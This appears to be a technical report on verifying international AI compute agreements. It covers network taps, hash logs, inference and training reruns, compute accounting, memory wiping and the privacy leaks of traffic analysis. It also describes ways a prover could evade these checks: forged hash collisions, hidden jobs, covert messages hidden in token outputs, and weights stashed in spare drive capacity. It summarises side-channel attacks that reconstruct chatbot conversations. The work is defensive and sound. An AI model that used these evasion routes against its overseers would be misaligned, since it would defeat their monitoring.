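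The hardest case is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a chip that hides its keys even from the machine's owner, so the prover has no keys to hand over. Cankaya reports that Nvidia is extending this kind of protection to more of its hardware, whereas Google's TPUs and AMD's and Amazon's AI chips do not encrypt the links between accelerators.

If the verifier needs to read the traffic and not just count bytes, the parties could ban TEE encryption on tapped links, but customers would lose protection against a dishonest operator. Cankaya argues that taps at the site edge could partly replace that protection, since they would record any customer data that the operator sent out. Alternatively, an active tap could decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic, but this would be more complicated and slower.

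### Can hashing keep up with the link?

A hash processor has to work as fast as the link it monitors. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* (2026) tested whether standard hardware can do this at 400 gigabits (50 GB) per second. Small packets are the hardest to handle because each packet adds a fixed amount of work, whatever its size. At the smallest standard size of 64 bytes, the link can carry 595 million packets per second, compared with about 5.5 million at 9,000 bytes.

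Amodo's engineers first hashed data already in the memory of a server with a 32-core AMD processor. SipHash-1-3, with 128-bit output, exceeded 400 gigabits per second at every packet size, while BLAKE3 did so only for inputs above about 4 KB. The results were worse when the engineers sent live traffic to the server from another machine.

| Packet size | Algorithms that kept up with live traffic |
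|---|---|
| 64 and 128 bytes | None |
| 512 bytes | None, though the gap was smaller |
| 1,500 bytes | SipHash and AES-GMAC |
| 4,096 bytes | SipHash and AES-GMAC |
| 9,000 bytes | All, including BLAKE3 |

At 64 bytes, the machine generating the traffic could not fill the link either, so the algorithms would have fallen further behind on a full link.

Every algorithm kept up with packets of about 9,000 bytes, a size operators often use for large transfers inside AI data centres. No algorithm kept up at 128 or 512 bytes, and a streamed answer with one token per packet produces packets of only 200 to 300 bytes. However, a typical link at the site edge runs at 100 gigabits per second rather than 400.

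The network processor, Nvidia's BlueField-3, did not reach the target with either method Amodo tried. This is the same type of card that can enforce a bandwidth limit on a 400-gigabit link. Its 16 processor cores were too slow for any of the algorithms. Its encryption hardware levelled off at about 162 gigabits per second because it had to read each packet from the card's memory and then write it back. The card has a faster mode that checks packets as they pass, but it outputs only whether each packet passed, not the hash.

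Using a whole server for each link is acceptable in a demonstration, but Amodo doubts that it would be at a site with more than 10,000 links, and plans to try FPGAs. Cankaya estimates that an FPGA costing about $4,000 could compute SHA-3 hashes at 410 gigabits per second using about 13% of its logic.

The choice of algorithm also affects who can check the hashes. SipHash and AES-GMAC, the fastest in the tests, both use a secret key. Amodo Design sees this as a possible advantage, because a prover without the key could not forge a record. But the prover also could not recompute the hashes to check that the verifier's device was leaking nothing, and the Secure Gateway Device depends on that check. Giving the prover the key would allow the check but remove the protection against forgery, since neither algorithm is designed to resist a forger who has the key. The Secure Gateway Device therefore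 needs an algorithm without a secret key, such as SHA-3 or BLAKE3, though BLAKE3 was the slowest in Amodo's live tests.

### The size of the log

With headers and the gap between packets, a 9,000-byte payload takes up 9,038 bytes on the link. If the tap computes a 16-byte hash for each packet, a full 400-gigabit link produces:

50 × 10⁹ ÷ 9,038 ≈ 5.5 million hashes per second

5.5 million × 16 bytes ≈ 90 MB per second

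The log is therefore about 0.2% of the size of the traffic, or nearly 8 TB a day for each direction. The log gets much larger as packets shrink. With 1,500-byte packets, it takes up about 520 MB per second, or 1% of the traffic, and with 64-byte packets, it takes up 9.5 GB per second, or 19%.

The verifier can avoid storing most of these hashes by having the tap arrange them in a Merkle tree. The tap hashes the hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, is left. *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for verification, uses this method. The tree for a minute of 9,000-byte packets would have about 330 million hashes at the bottom, but the verifier would need to store only the root. To show later that a particular packet belonged to the tree, the prover would supply the packet and 29 hashes from the tree, which total less than 500 bytes. The tree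 reduces storage but not the amount of hashing, because the tap still has to process every packet.

Shorter hashes would also save space, but different packets would soon share a hash by accident. If there are N possible hashes, the first collision should come after about √(πN/2) packets. With 8-byte hashes, that is 5.4 billion packets, or about 16 minutes of 9,000-byte traffic, while with 16-byte hashes it would take about 130,000 years.

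A prover might also look for collisions on purpose, so that it could send one payload and later produce another with the same hash. If the hash has no secret key, the prover can run this search on its own computers. Cankaya and colleagues use 200 trillion hashes per second as an upper limit for one specialised chip. At that rate, the prover could expect to find a collision between 16-byte hashes in about 32 hours. A log without a secret key should therefore use longer hashes, such as the 32-byte output of SHA-256, which would double the log's growth rate to 180 MB per second.

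The prover has to store much more than the verifier. Cankaya and colleagues consider a site with 100,000 GPUs that together produce 200 million tokens per second, each in its own 200-byte wrapper. A year of this traffic would take up 1,260 petabytes, or 45,000 hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The verifier's log would take up 200 petabytes with a 32-byte hash for every token, or 2 petabytes with one hash for every hundred tokens. The prover could reduce its storage by a similar factor by storing bare tokens and rebuilding the wrappers when needed.

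### Prototypes and designs

Other industries already use many of the parts. The German stock exchange has dozens of FPGA-based devices that record and timestamp trading traffic, and the German company Infodas makes an FPGA network card approved for NATO secrets. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo in 2026 built hardware prototypes of network taps for AI verification. Amodo is preparing a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s that combines taps with rerunning the recorded work, according to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026).

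The Secure Gateway Device and the random sampler for links between accelerators exist only as designs. Amodo has published a progress report on the engineering work that taps and reruns require. The report rates work on physical security, and on making sure that taps are correctly installed, as not on track, according to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. *Fides* lists new types of tap and reproducible network traffic as two further items from the report that nobody had started.

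If hashes cover packets, the traffic must be reproducible. A rerun may produce exactly the same answer, but the hashes will not match if the network software divides it into packets differently. For Amodo Design, the most important open question is how to define what the tap should hash. *Fides* tries one solution, checking that a whole message arrived intact regardless of packet order. It has run only on simulated data, not real GPU traffic.

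Lucid Computing is setting up a test on working hardware with 16 H100 GPUs at a government-funded research institute. The institute will choose how to attack the system, and the partners have agreed to publish the results even if the attacks succeed. But the system will commit to measurements of the traffic rather than to the traffic's contents, so the test will not show whether a tap that records content can withstand an attack.

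## Checking the record by running the work again

A matching hash confirms that the prover has kept the bytes that crossed the boundary, but it doesn't show how the prover's accelerators produced them. Suppose a log contains a question about tax law and a sensible answer. The answer could have come from the declared model, a more capable undeclared one, or a person. To tell these apart, the verifier needs the prover to claim that a particular model running particular code produced that answer from that question. Someone can then rerun the computation and compare the results.

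### From a hash to a verdict

In Cankaya's system overview, a check goes through these steps:

1. The prover declares its work. It keeps a manifest, a list that matches ranges of hashes to jobs, and records which model, software and hardware it used for each job.
2. The verifier picks hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to a closed evaluation environment.
3. The prover supplies the original data for those hashes, the manifest entries and the settings for a rerun.
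4. Computers in the environment recompute the hashes, put the packets back together into prompts and answers, and compare these with the manifest.
5. The computers rerun the declared work and compare the result with the recorded one.
6. They check the work against the rules, for instance by looking up the model on a list of permitted models.
7. If all the computers agree, a short result leaves the environment. When nothing is wrong, it might contain only the hashes that the verifier picked.

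The verifier must choose which part of the work to rerun only after the tap has sent the hashes, because a prover who knew the choice in advance could do just that part honestly. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so later tests could catch cheating that today's tests miss.

The evaluation environment would consist of at least three small clusters inside the prover's data centre, whose only outside connections are monitored links. The prover trusts one cluster, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last. The clusters come from separate suppliers and run different software, so a single flaw is unlikely to affect them all. Optical splitters feed the same data to each cluster, and nothing leaves unless the clusters' outputs match.

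Rerunning a large model requires fast AI chips, which are too complex for a state to fully trust. Cankaya's design therefore gives each party a trusted simple machine and an untrusted fast one. The simple machine sends the fast one the inputs but not the recorded answer. It then compares the two answers itself, so a rigged fast machine can't copy the recorded answer to fake a match.

A TEE would be a simpler place to run the check. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that a TEE's security depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip and on certificates that authenticate the chip. If the secrets leak or the manufacturer mishandles its keys, the guarantee fails. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust a commercial manufacturer to resist foreign governments, let alone its own. The more elaborate arrangement has a precedent in arms control. The CIVET system analyses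 radiation readings from nuclear warheads on simple, inspectable hardware and gives inspectors only a go or no-go result.

A check can fail in several ways, and not all of them suggest cheating. If the prover can't produce data that matches the hash, it has failed outright. If the data matches but the rerun gives a different answer, the declaration may be false or the equipment may have a fault, so the parties have to investigate. If the clusters disagree with each other, no result comes out and the disagreement needs explaining. A malicious cluster could cause a disagreement on purpose to signal one bit to the verifier, so Cankaya would limit how many disagreements the parties tolerate.

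### How many records to check

Rerunning everything would take about as much computing power as the original work. Random sampling makes this unnecessary. If a fraction p of the records is false, and checking a false record always exposes it, the chance that k random checks find at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With 3,200 checks and one false record in a thousand, this gives:

1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 0.96

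| Checks | Chance of catching 1% false records | Chance of catching 0.1% false records |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.99% | 63% |
| 3,200 | Almost 100% | 96% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | More than 99.99% |

Each random check has a probability p of landing on a false record, whether the site produced a million records or ten billion. Cankaya and colleagues therefore note that the number of checks need not grow with the site's traffic. Because checks add up over time, a verifier who made only 100 a day would have about a 95% chance of catching the same cheat within a month.

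However, the guarantee covers a share of the work, and the same share means more requests at a larger site. Cankaya's reference site of 200,000 GPUs handles about 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1% would be 17 million requests. If the prover misreported a single request that day, 3,200 checks would have about one chance in five million of finding it. If a rule makes even a handful of requests important, the number of checks would have to grow with traffic.

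The formula also gives every record equal weight. If some records represent far more computation than others, a cheater could hide most of its forbidden work in a few large ones, so the verifier should sample in proportion to computation. If a check exposes a false record only half the time, the verifier needs about twice as many checks.

Sampling might even make zero-knowledge proofs practical. These proofs show mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the prover's private inputs, so the parties would not need an evaluation environment. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out that model fingerprints and replay from checkpoints take little compute but give statistical guarantees, whereas proofs give cryptographic ones. If only a sample of the work were proved, the guarantee for the whole record would still be statistical.

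A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove one forward pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day at that speed. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the reference site's requests were false. But these proofs work with whole numbers, while accelerators round fractions during the computation, so the proved result may differ slightly from the recorded one.

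### Why honest reruns differ

Rounding causes trouble for ordinary reruns too. Computers store most fractions to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01.

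An accelerator adds up vast numbers of products for every token. The order in which it adds them depends partly on the chip, since different generations add different numbers of products at once. It also depends on the software, which picks different routines for different batch sizes. The batch, the group of requests processed together, changes from moment to moment as requests arrive and finish.

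The resulting errors are tiny, but when two candidate tokens are almost tied, they can change which one the model picks. Every later token then builds on a different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and gave 80 different answers.

The verifier can either measure how far the rerun departs from the record and accept small differences, or require enough information to reproduce the rounding exactly.

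### DiFR: accepting small differences

DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", relies on how most inference software picks tokens. The model gives every possible token a score, and the software adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A setting called temperature controls the strength of the noise. The noise comes from a random number generator that starts from a number called the seed, so anyone with the seed can reproduce the noise exactly.

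The verifier feeds the recorded prompt and answer through the declared model, adds the noise, and finds the token it would have picked at each position. If that is the recorded token, the difference is zero. Otherwise the difference is:

(verifier's token: score + noise) − (recorded token: score + noise)

Rounding could easily cause a difference of 0.01, but a difference of 3 is much harder to explain. The verifier averages the differences over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from honest runs. Since the whole answer is already known, the model can process all of it at once, typically with three to five times the throughput of writing it token by token.

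Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B in nine configurations each, with about a million output tokens per configuration. The honest configurations differed in GPU type, software, and how the operator split the model. The others had a deliberate fault, such as the wrong seed, a slightly higher temperature, or weights reduced to 4 bits each, which makes a model cheaper to run. More than 98% of tokens matched between honest runs.

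The next table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. Each figure is the probability that a faulty batch scores worse than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit KV cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
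| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

The small change in temperature was hard to detect because honest runs on A100 and H200 GPUs differed by a similar amount. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the prover, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even this change. No configuration used an entirely different model, but such a model should diverge more than a compressed copy of the original.

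The seed makes cheating much harder. Without it, the verifier can only check whether the recorded tokens were likely. Karvonen and colleagues defeated that simpler test by adjusting a compressed model's temperature until its tokens looked as likely as the original's, but DiFR still detected the compressed model.

A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed copies of the model's internal activations. It detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly with two tokens, and an 8-bit cache with 16. But a prover could write any text, run the declared model over it afterwards and record genuine activations, so this version can't establish that the model generated the text. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both versions together where the stakes are highest.

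The method needs the model's weights, the seeds and the exact procedure for picking tokens. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested it with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to accept or reject. They tried it on five public services that offer Llama 3.1 8B. Two diverged from the reference partly because they used an older prompt format, so a mismatch can have an innocent cause.

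Statistical checks are hard to combine with random sampling. If a check wrongly flags 1% of honest records, running it on 3,200 honest records will produce about 32 false alarms. Pooling tokens from many records reduces false alarms but dilutes the evidence against a prover who cheats on only one request in a thousand.

Tolerance also leaves room for hidden messages. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that these could carry about 0.1 bits per token, even with the seed fixed. At a busy site with 200,000 GPUs, that would add up to about 40 megabits per second, enough to make the theft of model weights a concern.

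### Exact reruns and their cost

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of the apparent randomness is only missing information. A rerun can reproduce every bit if the prover records:

- the type of accelerator
- the exact weights, at the precision the operator used
- how the operator split the model across accelerators
- the versions of all the software
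- the batch size at each forward pass

Only the batch size changes during normal operation, and recording it takes one whole number per pass. With these conditions fixed, repeated runs of unmodified inference software gave identical results, even on different cards of the same type. The exceptions were a few compressed models whose software used routines that added the results of parallel calculations in whatever order they finished. That order varies from run to run and nobody can reconstruct it, so a prover would have to avoid such routines.

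In these tests, a request's result could depend on how many other requests shared its batch, but never on their contents. However, *Signed but Steerable* (2026) examined software that turns text into vectors for document search, and found that one form of 8-bit compression shifted results by up to 0.03 depending on the other inputs in the batch. A prover who used this compression would have to record whole batches.

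The verifier doesn't necessarily need the same accelerators. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. For blocks of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, the program matched every intermediate value on four types of GPU when they ran an open library of routines. With Nvidia's own library, it matched in most cases but failed on short inputs on the H100, where the library sometimes uses a proprietary routine.

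Emulation is slow, but sampling keeps the total work manageable. Cankaya considers 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, run through a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. The arithmetic alone would occupy about three server processors for a day, and emulation would multiply that by at least ten.

Operators can instead use routines that always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, did this, which reduced throughput by about 20%. DeepSeek's 2026 report on its V4 model describes a full set of such routines with minimal overhead. If other developers adopt similar routines, making exact reruns of inference possible may soon add very little overhead for the prover.

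### Checking a training run

Training poses a different problem because each step depends on all the steps before it. In principle the verifier could record every gradient, but that would be too much data to be practical. In the earlier example of a 671-billion-parameter model, each node sends 134 GB per second. Over 90 days that is about 1,000 petabytes per node, nearly as much as a year of wrapped text from a site with 100,000 GPUs.

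Gradients can be computed from the weights and the training data, so the prover can store the weights and data and recompute the gradients on demand. It saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the state of the run, at regular intervals. At eight bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of this model takes up about 5.4 TB. Saving one every 500 ten-second steps would require roughly 8 PB over the whole 90-day run. To check an interval, the evaluation environment loads the checkpoint from the start of that interval, repeats the steps on the recorded data and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

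Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, built a system of this kind for fine-tuning with LoRA. The trainer commits to a record of every step, and each record includes the hash of the one before, so nobody can reorder or replace the records later. Besides the weights, a checkpoint has to contain the optimiser's running averages, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data, because a rerun that lacked any of these would diverge from the original run.

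In one test, Xia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps, saved a checkpoint every five, and planted three false entries in the record. A random challenge selected ten steps. The checker accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, where the recorded update size was zero but the rerun produced about 0.085. The check took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. Two targeted checks caught the other two false entries.

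Reruns on matching hardware and software reproduced all 2,100 tested steps bit for bit, across models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Forcing the additions into a fixed order was the main source of overhead. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the full system slowed training by 13% to 50%, with the largest slowdown on the longest texts.

It is uncertain how well this would work for a frontier training run. The backward pass often uses routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order, although Cankaya notes that leading developers already prefer fixed-order alternatives for stability. The reruns would also take a lot of compute. If the 671-billion-parameter run used 16,384 GPUs, as Llama 3.1 405B did, a 72-GPU rack working at the same speed per GPU would need about 13 days to repeat one 500-step interval. More frequent checkpoints would shorten the reruns but take up more storage.

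Sampling also offers less protection in training. A prover who serves a forbidden model has to misreport many requests to gain much, but in training a single false step might be enough, such as swapping in weights the prover trained elsewhere. Every later step would then follow correctly from those weights and pass its check. The 90-day run has about 1,555 intervals, so checking 100 of them at random would find a single bad interval only about 6% of the time.

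The verifier can improve its chance of selecting a tampered step by first checking steps where the error or the weights changed unusually. Xia and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, measuring the time needed for a 90% chance of selecting a tampered step. When the trainer had raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, the method took 49% to 67% less time than uniform sampling. It missed every case where the trainer had skipped updates, and the check then took 38% longer than uniform sampling. Swapping the weights should cause a conspicuous jump unless the new weights are close to the old ones.

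### Correctness and completeness

The checks so far test correctness, meaning that the declared work happened as described. A prover could pass them all while also running work it never declared, so they don't establish completeness, meaning that no other work happened.

Baker and colleagues say a verifier has to establish four things: that the prover described its declared work accurately, that this work follows the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and that there are no undeclared data centres. A cheating prover would target whichever of these checks is easiest to defeat, so a very accurate rerun is of little use if half the accelerators' time is unexplained. Xia and colleagues state the same limit for their own system, in which passing an audit does not establish how much computing power the trainer used.

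A traffic log can't rule out hidden work inside the boundary, so Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting. The declared jobs must account for all the large-scale computation the chips performed, because any spare capacity could have gone to a hidden job.

A calculation based on a chip's rated speed leaves far too much of its capacity unaccounted for. Llama 3.1 405B performs about two operations per parameter for each token. At the rate Scher and Thiergart used, about 310 tokens per second per GPU, this comes to 250 trillion operations per second, roughly a quarter of an H100's rated 16-bit speed. Training typically reaches about 40% of the rated speed, so on paper the remaining three-quarters would have room for a full training job.

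In practice the chip can't use much of that capacity, because it spends time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The verifier therefore needs to know how long the declared work takes on that hardware and how much memory it uses. Cankaya proposes simulating both and comparing the results with the number of tokens or gradients the site produced. Other researchers are developing this kind of resource accounting, but they had not published it when Cankaya wrote the overview.

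Exact reruns can supply part of the evidence. If the prover secretly added requests to a batch, the rounding errors in the declared answers might not match the declared batch size. But Cankaya found that neighbouring batch sizes sometimes give identical results, and that batch size has no effect while a model reads prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. Routines whose results don't depend on batch size make reruns easiest, but they remove this evidence. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require routines whose results do depend on batch size. Even then, a hidden job that ran between batches would leave the answers unchanged, and the verifier would have to rely on timing or power sensors.

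### Wiping the memory

A hidden job also needs space to store its weights. The verifier can deny it that space by filling all of a machine's memory with random data, which the prover can't compress. The verifier then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and times the replies. If the prover has kept a hidden model in memory, some of the random data must be missing or stored elsewhere.

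The timing is meant to expose data stored elsewhere. A server reads its own main memory in roughly 0.1 microseconds, while fetching data from another server takes 1 to 2 microseconds and reading a fast solid-state drive takes at least 3 microseconds. The prover must also not be able to regenerate the data on demand, or it could answer without storing it.

Cankaya estimates that wiping the working memory of a whole pod would take tens of minutes, and wiping its solid-state drives hours. A half-hour wipe once a week would use about 0.3% of the pod's time. A hidden training run would then have to start again every week unless the prover could smuggle the weights out past the tap and back in. By the earlier estimate, a 72-GPU rack takes six months to perform 10²⁴ operations, so it could complete about 4 × 10²² between wipes. But drives have some spare capacity that users can't erase, and a prover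 might be able to hide a small model there.

Amodo Design has run a first memory-wiping experiment, which Cankaya describes as early-stage work. The timing part is less advanced. Cankaya knows of no demonstration in which a device on the network could distinguish one server's memory from another's. Most earlier methods put the timer on or next to the machine under test, which would require a probe for every server. Disconnecting the servers from each other during the wipe would make such fine timing unnecessary, but would interrupt more of the site's work.

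## What each kind of observation exposes to the verifier

A prover wants the verifier to learn whether it follows the rules and as little else as possible. Sarbakysh and Moskvin count privacy among the advantages of measuring traffic volume, because the reports contain no personal information or sensitive company data. They add that the figures could leak something about the models, depending on who sees them, but expect that risk to be easy to manage. The reports do largely protect customers' conversations, but they protect an operator's business secrets less well.

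### What totals reveal about the operator

On a node that only serves text, traffic is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. If a node's outgoing traffic averages 200 KB per second at two bytes per token, it is producing 100,000 tokens per second, or 8.6 billion a day. At, say, $10 per million tokens, that output would be worth about $86,000 a day. A verifier who didn't know how the operator encodes its tokens could get this figure badly wrong but would still see the trend, since twice the traffic usually means about twice the business. Readings every 15 seconds would also show outages, the response to a product launch, and the hours when customers are awake, which hints at where they live.

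Loading a model exposes its size, because the bytes that enter the node add up to the size of the weights, however coarse the readings are. If a node takes in 1.342 TB, the model probably has 671 billion parameters at 16 bits each, 1.3 trillion at 8 bits or 2.7 trillion at 4 bits. Some developers keep the parameter count secret. The timing of the load also suggests when a new model went into service.

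If an agreement allows some training, the counts show when each run starts, stops and breaks down. A competitor could use this to estimate when the next model will be ready. For low-communication training without compression, the counts also reveal the model's size, because each exchange sends one update as large as the model.

Encryption doesn't hide any of this, but padding can. An operator could add meaningless data to keep each node's traffic at a constant 500 KB per second. That would stay below both of Sarbakysh and Moskvin's alarm thresholds and add at most 43 GB a day per node. Every reading would then be the same, except while a model was loading.

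The verifier could also settle for less information, such as a monitor's report of only whether traffic stayed below the threshold. A hard limiter that both sides trust need not report anything. Both options are safer for the operator's secrets than reporting how much traffic was measured.

### What packet sizes and timing reveal about conversations

Chatbots usually send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. Encryption hides the text, but the encrypted message is normally longer than the original by a fixed amount, so anyone who records the packets can estimate the length of each piece. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) used these lengths to infer what chatbots had written. Lengths alone leave many possibilities, since a sentence missing a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun has nearly 800,000 grammatical completions, but chatbots write in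 a predictable style, and a language model trained on their answers can often guess the right words. They accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's answers and inferred the topic of 55%, and demonstrated the attack on ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot.

*Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) describes an attack that uses only packet timing, so hiding packet lengths doesn't stop it. Some methods of speeding up inference, such as speculative decoding, produce predictable text faster than difficult text, so the gaps between packets depend on what the model is writing. On open-source systems, the attack distinguished topics such as medical advice and coding with more than 90% precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, it could tell certain messages apart or infer the user's language, a much weaker result.

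McDonald and Bar Or (2025), two Microsoft researchers, tested a wider range of services in *Whisper Leak*. They imagined an internet provider or government looking for people who discuss one sensitive topic. They sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on packet sizes and timing. On a scale where 100% means perfect detection, the best classifier scored at least 97% for 17 of the models, and the lowest score was 71%.

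McDonald and Bar Or also projected what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, they estimated that an observer could find 5% to 20% of those conversations with no false alarms. Their sample was too small to establish that there would be no false alarms. Even if none of the 11,716 unrelated questions caused one, the true false-alarm rate could still be about one in 4,000, and false alarms would then far outnumber correct detections. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projection conservatively.

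They tested three remedies: adding random padding to each message, sending tokens in batches, and inserting fake packets. Each one lowered the score on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually resistant, from about 98% to between 93% and 95%. Batches of five or more tokens removed most of the risk for most of the other models. Fake packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had deployed fixes by November 2025. Other companies declined or did not reply.

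McDonald and Bar Or thought that padding probably made the attack impractical with current techniques. However, *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of deploying a chatbot and found full defences in only one. In medical and legal applications with some padding or batching, it recovered an average of about 70% of the information in each conversation, including the user's prompts. The attacker had first collected sample conversations from the same application, and the narrow range of subjects probably helped.

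Packet records can also identify the model. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different measurements of 60,000 encrypted exchanges identified which of ten open models was in use. In the table, a "burst" is an unbroken series of packets in one direction.

| What the observer measures | Correct identifications |
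|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 10% |
| Total size of the answer | 23% |
| Average rate | 32% |
| Gaps between packets | 59% |
| Sizes of bursts | 87% |
| All 168 measurements, including the request | 96% |

The classifier could distinguish two models built on the same base model, one of which had extra training in scientific reasoning. Using only the traffic from the answers, it also sorted prompts into six categories, such as coding and summarising, with 67% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. The conditions favoured the observer, who knew all the candidate models and could isolate each exchange. Adding instructions around the prompts cut its accuracy at identifying models from 93% to 70%.

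In most of these studies, the observer watches one user's connection. A verifier with packet records from the edge of a site would see every customer's connection, and could open an account to collect reference samples. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which looks for unauthorised AI agents on company computers, warns that inferring topics from traffic comes "uncomfortably close to the content that a governance tool should not look at". The same concern applies to a treaty, so the parties should protect encrypted packet records almost as carefully as content, even though the records are metadata.

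### Why a 15-second total hides individual customers

The attacks on conversations need a sequence of sizes or times from one conversation. A 500-token answer might produce 500 sizes and 500 times. A 15-second byte count, by contrast, is one total for all the traffic that crossed the link in that time.

Suppose a 72-GPU node sends out tokens at the DeepSeek-R1 rate of 1.4 MB per second. A 15-second reading then covers about 10.8 million tokens, enough for 21,600 answers of 500 tokens each. If requests arrive independently, the number of answers per reading has a standard deviation of about √21,600, or 147, so one more answer shifts the reading by 1/147 of a standard deviation. Even for the best test of whether that answer was sent, the false-positive and false-negative rates would sum to about 0.997, where 1 is no better than guessing. The reading reveals even less about the answer's topic,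 because answers on many topics have the same length.

This protection depends on each reading covering many requests from many users. In one of Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests, the text model received a query every two seconds, so a reading covered only seven or eight requests. On a node that quiet, or one reserved for a single customer, a verifier could tell from the counts when people were working and roughly how much they asked. An army or intelligence service might consider that sensitive. The parties could combine the readings from many nodes or report less often, but either change would make it easier for a prover to hide a short burst of training traffic.

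### What a full log contains

A full log from the edge of a site would contain every prompt and answer. At the rate Cankaya and colleagues assume for 100,000 GPUs, the answers alone would come to 17 trillion tokens a day, about 16 times as much text as Covenant-72B was trained on. A rival with the log could read customers' conversations and use the answers to train an imitation of the model.

On storage links, the log would include the model's weights, so anyone who obtained one complete recording of the model loading would have a copy of it. The same links carry training data, which may be confidential or expensive to replace. Traffic between accelerators is harder to interpret but still sensitive, because it includes activations and caches computed from customers' text, and gradients computed from the training data.

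Even small samples can expose a lot to the verifier. If a tap kept a random 0.01% of the weights each time a server loaded the same model, the verifier would have about 63% of the model after 10,000 loads. At the edge, 0.01% of a day's answers would still be 1.7 billion tokens.

### What hashes and closed evaluation leave exposed

With hashes and closed evaluation, the content stays in the prover's building and only short verdicts leave it. If the verifier makes 3,200 checks a day and each returns one bit, it learns at most 400 bytes a day from the verdicts. At that rate, copying a 671-billion-parameter model would take about nine million years.

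A log of hashes still contains metadata. If each hash has a timestamp and covers a known number of packets, the verifier can estimate the operator's business volume much as it could from byte counts. Hashing packets in larger groups makes the timing less precise but doesn't hide long-term growth.

Even a single bit can reveal sensitive information if the verifier is free to choose the question, for example by asking whether a record mentions a missile programme. The parties therefore have to agree on the tests in advance, and the prover has to be able to check that the evaluation software runs only those tests.

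In this arrangement, the prover has to trust its own cluster in the evaluation environment and the optical parts that control where data can go, but not the verifier's computers. Inspectors are another risk, since they enter a building full of secrets and may notice or take away more than the agreement allows.

### The burden of keeping the originals

Hashes are useful only if the prover keeps data that it might otherwise delete. The drives to store this data are cheap compared with the data centre, but the risk to privacy may be more serious. A year of prompts and answers is an attractive target for hackers, and a court might order the prover to hand some of them over.

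If the taps hash encrypted traffic, the prover also has to keep the keys. Storing them gives up a protection of modern encryption, which normally uses temporary keys and discards them after each session so that someone who breaks in later can't decrypt old recordings.

Keeping everything may also conflict with data protection law or with contracts that promise deletion. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, lets people require a company to erase their data in some circumstances. The verifier could not tell a record the prover deleted for this reason from one it destroyed to hide cheating. The parties could agree on a fixed retention period. Keeping records for 90 days instead of a year would cut storage by about three-quarters, but the verifier could no longer recheck work older than that.

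### What cloud providers already see

Many AI developers rent their computers from cloud companies, which already know much of what a byte count would reveal. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) write that providers have at least billing records and basic data on how customers use the hardware. They judge this is probably enough to tell large-scale training from inference and to measure how much computation a customer used. Rahman and Tajdari's 2026 telemetry results support the first part of that judgment, at least for customers who do not disguise their work.

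Without access to a customer's code and data, a provider can't establish what data a model was trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues suggest that confidential computing, which processes data in protected hardware, might eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

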